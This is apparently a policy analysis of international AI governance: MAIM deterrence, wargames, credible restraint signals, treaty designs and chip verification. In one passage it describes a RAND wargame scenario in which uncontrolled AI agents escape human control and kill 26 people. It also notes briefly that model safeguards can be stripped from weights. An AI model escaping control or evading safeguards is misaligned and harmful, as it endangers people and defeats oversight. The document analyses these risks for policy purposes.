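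Detection is the harder problem. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a bid for dominance in a given year. If intelligence agencies catch 90 per cent of real bids but also raise an alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one, only about a third of their alarms will be real, and most attacks based on them would hit a project that was not a bid for dominance. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, 83 per cent of alarms would be real. MAIM therefore needs much of the verification a treaty would, although its supporters offer it partly as a way to avoid long treaty negotiations.

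In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues for faster development because governments are most likely to miscalculate during the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. MAIM would prolong that period, since its purpose is to postpone superintelligence.

Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate, so neither could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM striking first is the policy. In Jervis's terms, attack has the advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment offers total dominance. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect their infrastructure well enough that an attack would not be worthwhile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic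 Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly argues for a strategy of resilience that tries neither to win the race nor to slow it.

Resilience creates its own security dilemma. Mazarr's resilience measures include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make it harder to attack but also harder to inspect. A rival that could no longer find the data centres might suspect they held a secret project.

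A third state has little reason to join in a threat of sabotage. If the threat works, the state benefits without having contributed. If it fails, the attacks that follow may hit the state's own territory, because the possible targets include chip factories, the most important of which are in Taiwan. A country that hosts American data centres could also become a target. The danger grows with the number of states able to attack, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect any rival that finds a project intolerable to act. If five states each had a 10 per cent chance of attacking by mistake in a given year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41 per cent. MAIM may appeal to a government that fears both great powers because it would restrain both, but that government can benefit without joining in the threat.

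### What players chose in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how officials might react to such crises in a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Girven reports 52 runs across nine scenarios. In each two-hour run, a group discusses an unfolding crisis, usually playing advisers to the American president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted government support. Players who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. The race models described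 earlier depend on the same two judgements.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a different scenario, Robot Insurgency. It opened with a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not do both, so their response depended on finding out who was responsible. When they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack, all four groups called for international cooperation, including with China, and wished a back channel to Beijing had already been in place.

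Players in Robot Insurgency spoke of other governments mainly as partners in an emergency. They wanted plans for bringing those governments together quickly, but the scenario did not require them to persuade an ally to withhold anything. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus asked for early warning and better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, which would also require foreign help.

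*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. These states are likely to be among those asked to cooperate. Players considered whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted partners or broadly, even with adversaries. Interest in the broader option suggests that a common danger can make states willing to cooperate across blocs, though passing on a warning is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up exports.

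The players in these games also had an advantage over real governments. In Robot Insurgency, the organisers told them that AI had escaped, so nobody had to convince them that the danger was real.

### Promises that a rival could believe

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They doubt that AI would necessarily make trampling possible, but a rival that believed it possible might attack early to prevent it.

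Ordinary diplomatic promises are hard to trust here because they would have to hold through a huge shift in power, after which the United States might no longer care what other countries thought of it. Leaders and their aims also change, and overwhelming power may itself change what leaders want. International relations scholars therefore look for costly signals, actions that a state planning to break its word would be unwilling to take.

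| Type of signal | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that damages the state's reputation if it breaks its word | A dominant state may not need its reputation |
| Sunk costs | The state pays now, whatever it does later | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment costs | The state pays over time, whatever it does later | An aggressive state would pay too |
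| Reducible costs | The state pays now and recovers the money if it keeps its word | The sum must exceed the gains from aggression |

Sunk costs cannot show that a state is peaceful, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack. Surviving the wait gives it a chance to dominate, so it would accept sunk costs at least as large to look peaceful.

Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. The United States could put some of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if Washington attacked a rival. This assurance would weaken quickly unless Washington kept adding chips. If a fifth of American chips were abroad and the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the same chips would be 8 per cent of the total after one year and 3 per cent after two. Washington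 might also try to take the chips back by force, though it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

A stronger assurance, called a foreclosure guarantee, would make aggression impossible. For example, an AI system might refuse to help design weapons for a first strike, or a weapon might fire only in response to an attack. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably, and a safe system might help build a successor that lacks the same safeguard. Locking in an AI's behaviour would also make mistakes harder to correct.

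Smaller steps are possible sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. Congress could also tighten its control over the use of force. A 2014 bill covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Similar wording today could miss an AI-directed first strike, which could be over in hours and involve no soldiers.

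Weak assurances may still be enough to prevent an attack, because rivals are uncertain about the threat. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that AI could give a state total dominance, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that Washington would use it against China. Multiplied together, these put the overall danger at 12 per cent. If Beijing would attack only above 10 per cent, an assurance that halved the chance of Washington using AI against China would cut the danger to 6 per cent, and Beijing would not attack.

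Third states would care whom a promise covered. In the earlier example of the Vassal's Wager, if the patron raised the chance that it would respect its allies' sovereignty from 70 to 90 per cent, joining would be worthwhile once its chance of winning reached about 43 per cent, rather than 60. But if it credibly offered the same 90 per cent to every country, neutral states would be as safe as allies if it won and safer if it lost, so they would have no reason to join. A promise that reassured Beijing could therefore make it harder for Washington to recruit a bloc.

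The same promise would make it easier to ask for particular goods. In the earlier example, if the promise removed the key supplier's cost of 5 for added reliance, the remaining costs would equal the benefit of 20, and a very small payment would persuade the supplier to help.

### Sharing the benefits or the controls

A winner could also promise to share its gains. In the RAND race example, if the winner agreed to give the loser 20 of its 100, the shared danger needed to make mutual restraint stable would fall from 16 to 8. If both sides thought there was only an even chance that the winner would keep the promise, the threshold would fall only to 12, so a danger of 10 would no longer be enough. The effect of the offer therefore depends heavily on whether it can be enforced.

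Middle powers have the same difficulty. In the earlier bargaining example, a weaker state's share of a deal for frontier AI fell from 65 to 40 when the rival supplier disappeared. A patron could guarantee access on the old terms, but it could break the guarantee once it had no competitor.

Shared control gives the weaker state a way to respond. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which the members of an agreement hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any member can stop development by withholding its key. If the weaker state could use its key to impose a loss of 50 on the patron, and the two still split the gains from agreement evenly, the weaker state's share would return to 65. This works only if the patron can't bypass the key and the weaker state dares to use it. Giving keys to many states also makes stoppages more likely. With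 ten holders, each 95 per cent likely to cooperate in a given year and acting independently, the chance of a year without a stoppage would be only 60 per cent. Requiring several holders to act together to stop development would reduce that risk, but each would then have less influence.

### A treaty led by the two great powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. The two countries would form an executive council that decided by consensus, and each could veto proposals from a technical body below the council. Other states could join the council if its existing members agreed.

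The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴, so the limit is below what developers had reached by early 2025. Existing models could keep running. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

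At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the banned level of training compute. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. After three years, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 54 days. They therefore also want to restrict research on more capable general AI, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

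By one estimate, an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause with China would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did, so a treaty would need other members. Members could use AI chips under supervision, while countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Those countries could also face sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their AI projects.

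A state would find this joint request easier to accept than one from Washington alone, because no rival great power would punish it for agreeing. Without the 6 for retaliation, the key supplier's costs would fall from 25 to 19, just below its benefit. The treaty would also limit both of the projects the state might fear. But its two patrons would be acting together, so it could no longer play one against the other. A government averse to dependence might welcome the limits but object to who enforced them.

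Taiwan's disputed status complicates the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear plants as a precedent, because international inspectors visit them under a three-way arrangement with the United States. The larger obstacle is that neither great power wants the treaty at present. Scher and colleagues recognise this and suggest starting with transparency measures.

### A treaty started by middle powers

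Another design would let middle powers start a treaty without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population, and it could use verification rules like MIRI's. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member pursued more dangerous research, the penalties would rise from targeted sanctions to broad embargoes and then to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

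To meet the population requirement, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would need India or several other large developing countries. On rough 2025 figures, those six have about 30 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates but only about 9 per cent of world population. The European Union and India could meet both requirements by themselves.

Waiting to act until enough members have joined reduces free-riding, since no member has to bear the costs first. Acting together also spreads the retaliation. If ten members equally shared the retaliation costs of 6 that the key supplier expected, the supplier's total costs would fall to 19.6, again just under its benefit of 20. If the retaliation were not shared, the other nine could each pay the supplier 1 and still be 19 better off.

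These savings might disappear, because the treaty would be aimed at the United States as well as China. The supplier could lose both markets, and Washington could withhold the American parts used in Dutch lithography machines. European and Asian allies would also risk losing American protection. The import restrictions would hurt members early, since they would give up the best foreign AI services before they had anything comparable. The plan would work best if it started well before superintelligence seemed close, because a superpower that expected total victory within a year might accept even complete isolation.

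### An AI cartel

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have explored the idea of an "AI cartel", in which the United States and China would keep the most dangerous systems from everyone else, much as the superpowers colluded to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The two countries might accept this more readily than limits on themselves, but it would not stop them from racing each other.

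The table compares the three arrangements. Its entries are rough judgements.

| | Treaty led by the United States and China | Treaty started by middle powers | AI cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree first | Both great powers | States with 20% of world GDP and population | Both great powers |
| Limits on the leaders | Strict | Strict if they join, penalties if they don't | Few |
| Third state's best reason to join | Restrains both projects without retaliation from either | Gives it a say in the rules | Access on the leaders' terms |
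| Third state's main worry | Two patrons acting together | Retaliation from both | Lasting exclusion from frontier AI |

### Agreements in the Intelligence Rising games

Intelligence Rising, which began as a free-form exercise in 2018, is a game about a race to transformative AI. Teams play AI companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. Across 43 games over about four years, players repeatedly reached international agreements but had recurring trouble keeping them robust. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

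In the games described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), a race usually develops between the companies, which emphasise safety when talking to governments but often neglect it internally. A treaty signed only by governments would be weak against this. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. This is roughly what MAIM predicts, except that the threat of attack has not prevented the race. The games can't show how often real governments would act this way, because players lose nothing when a war starts.

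### What verification must show, and to whom

A limit on training is hard to check. If a country hid 10,000 H100s and ran them at half speed, it could exceed MIRI's proposed limit in less than three days. Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 66 times the capacity of those 10,000 chips. Inspectors therefore have to find chips that already exist as well as track new ones.

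Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a government may honestly register all its chips and still fail to convince its rival. Military sites are the most awkward case, because a government may refuse inspectors even when it has nothing to hide. Secret research programmes pose the same problem. It helps that few people can advance frontier AI, since others would notice if leading researchers disappeared from public life. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such people, and propose interviews and whistleblower protection.

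| What a state must show | Possible evidence | Who most needs it |
|---|---|---|
| It has no large hidden clusters | Sales records, power use, intelligence, surprise inspections | The rival great power |
| Its known chips do only permitted work | Inspectors on site, monitoring devices on chips | The rival and states that supply the chips |
| It has no secret research programme | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | The rival great power |
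| Its AI would not help attack others | Tests of the model, proof that nobody has altered it since | The rival and dependent allies |
| Other suppliers are not backfilling | Shared trade and shipment records | States that have given up sales |

Proof of how a model behaves is especially easy to invalidate. Patell and Guest note that someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, so inspectors would have to check that the tested version was still the one in use. Inspections may also reveal the inspected state's trade or military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and either might suspect the other of tampering with it. If no monitoring method was good enough, states could switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm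 it, but they would lose the services those chips provided.

A state asked to withhold exports needs different evidence than a rival does. Beijing wants to know whether Washington has a secret project. The Netherlands would want to know that too, along with whether Japanese firms were selling what Dutch firms had withheld and whether American chips were still reaching China. Without that reassurance, it might drop out, as members of earlier sanctions coalitions often did. In the MIRI proposal, the United States and China would each carry out their own checks, and the council would choose which other members could see sensitive information. A supplier without access would have to trust what the great powers told it. Giving suppliers their own inspectors, or at least a right to see the results, would make it easier for them to defend the lost exports at home.

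### How an agreement would end

A government may hesitate to join a treaty if it can't tell how long the treaty will last. Finke examined arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly deal with a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

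A good condition for relaxing the limits on AI would have to reflect how dangerous AI actually is, even though companies would have a strong financial interest in making the danger look low. It would also have to be clear enough for rivals to agree on whether it had been met. These aims conflict because progress in safety is hard to measure. A fixed date is unambiguous but ignores whether AI has become safer. A panel of experts might be better informed, but governments might feel they had given up too much control.

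Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing restrictions later. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave before the period ends with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

Four months' notice would be much less useful to a middle power. If the United States withdrew, China could restart its own programme, but the Netherlands or South Korea could not build a frontier system in that time. Either country could stop supplying the state that left, but a cut-off works slowly against a state that already has its chips. Requiring the leading powers to give longer notice than everyone else would help, if they complied.

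The limits in the MIRI proposal would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Because council decisions need consensus, either great power could keep the limits in place for everyone, and most members would have no vote. This is a serious drawback for a government that mainly fears falling permanently behind its rival, though one that mainly fears extinction may tolerate it.

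### The shrinking time for restraint

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Some are reversible, such as a refusal to accept inspections. Others are almost impossible to reverse, including advances in algorithms and the creation of a model that is dangerous in itself or can build a dangerous successor.

Creating such a model would change what a treaty had to cover. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive, and no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would have to watch small clusters everywhere, including those in states that had never tried to build frontier AI.

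Better algorithms lead to the same result more gradually. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the high end, 16 H100s that now need four years for a banned training run could match its result in about 24 days after one year of progress. AI systems that automate AI research would also weaken any treaty that relied on tracking human researchers.

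A government that expects a treaty might stockpile unregistered chips, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. Middle powers may unintentionally add to the problem, because the national computing programmes they are building to reduce their dependence spread chips across more countries and create more sites to inspect. Registering those chips from the start would preserve the option of a later agreement without requiring a government to choose a side. Registration would be easiest at the factory, while only a few companies make advanced chips.
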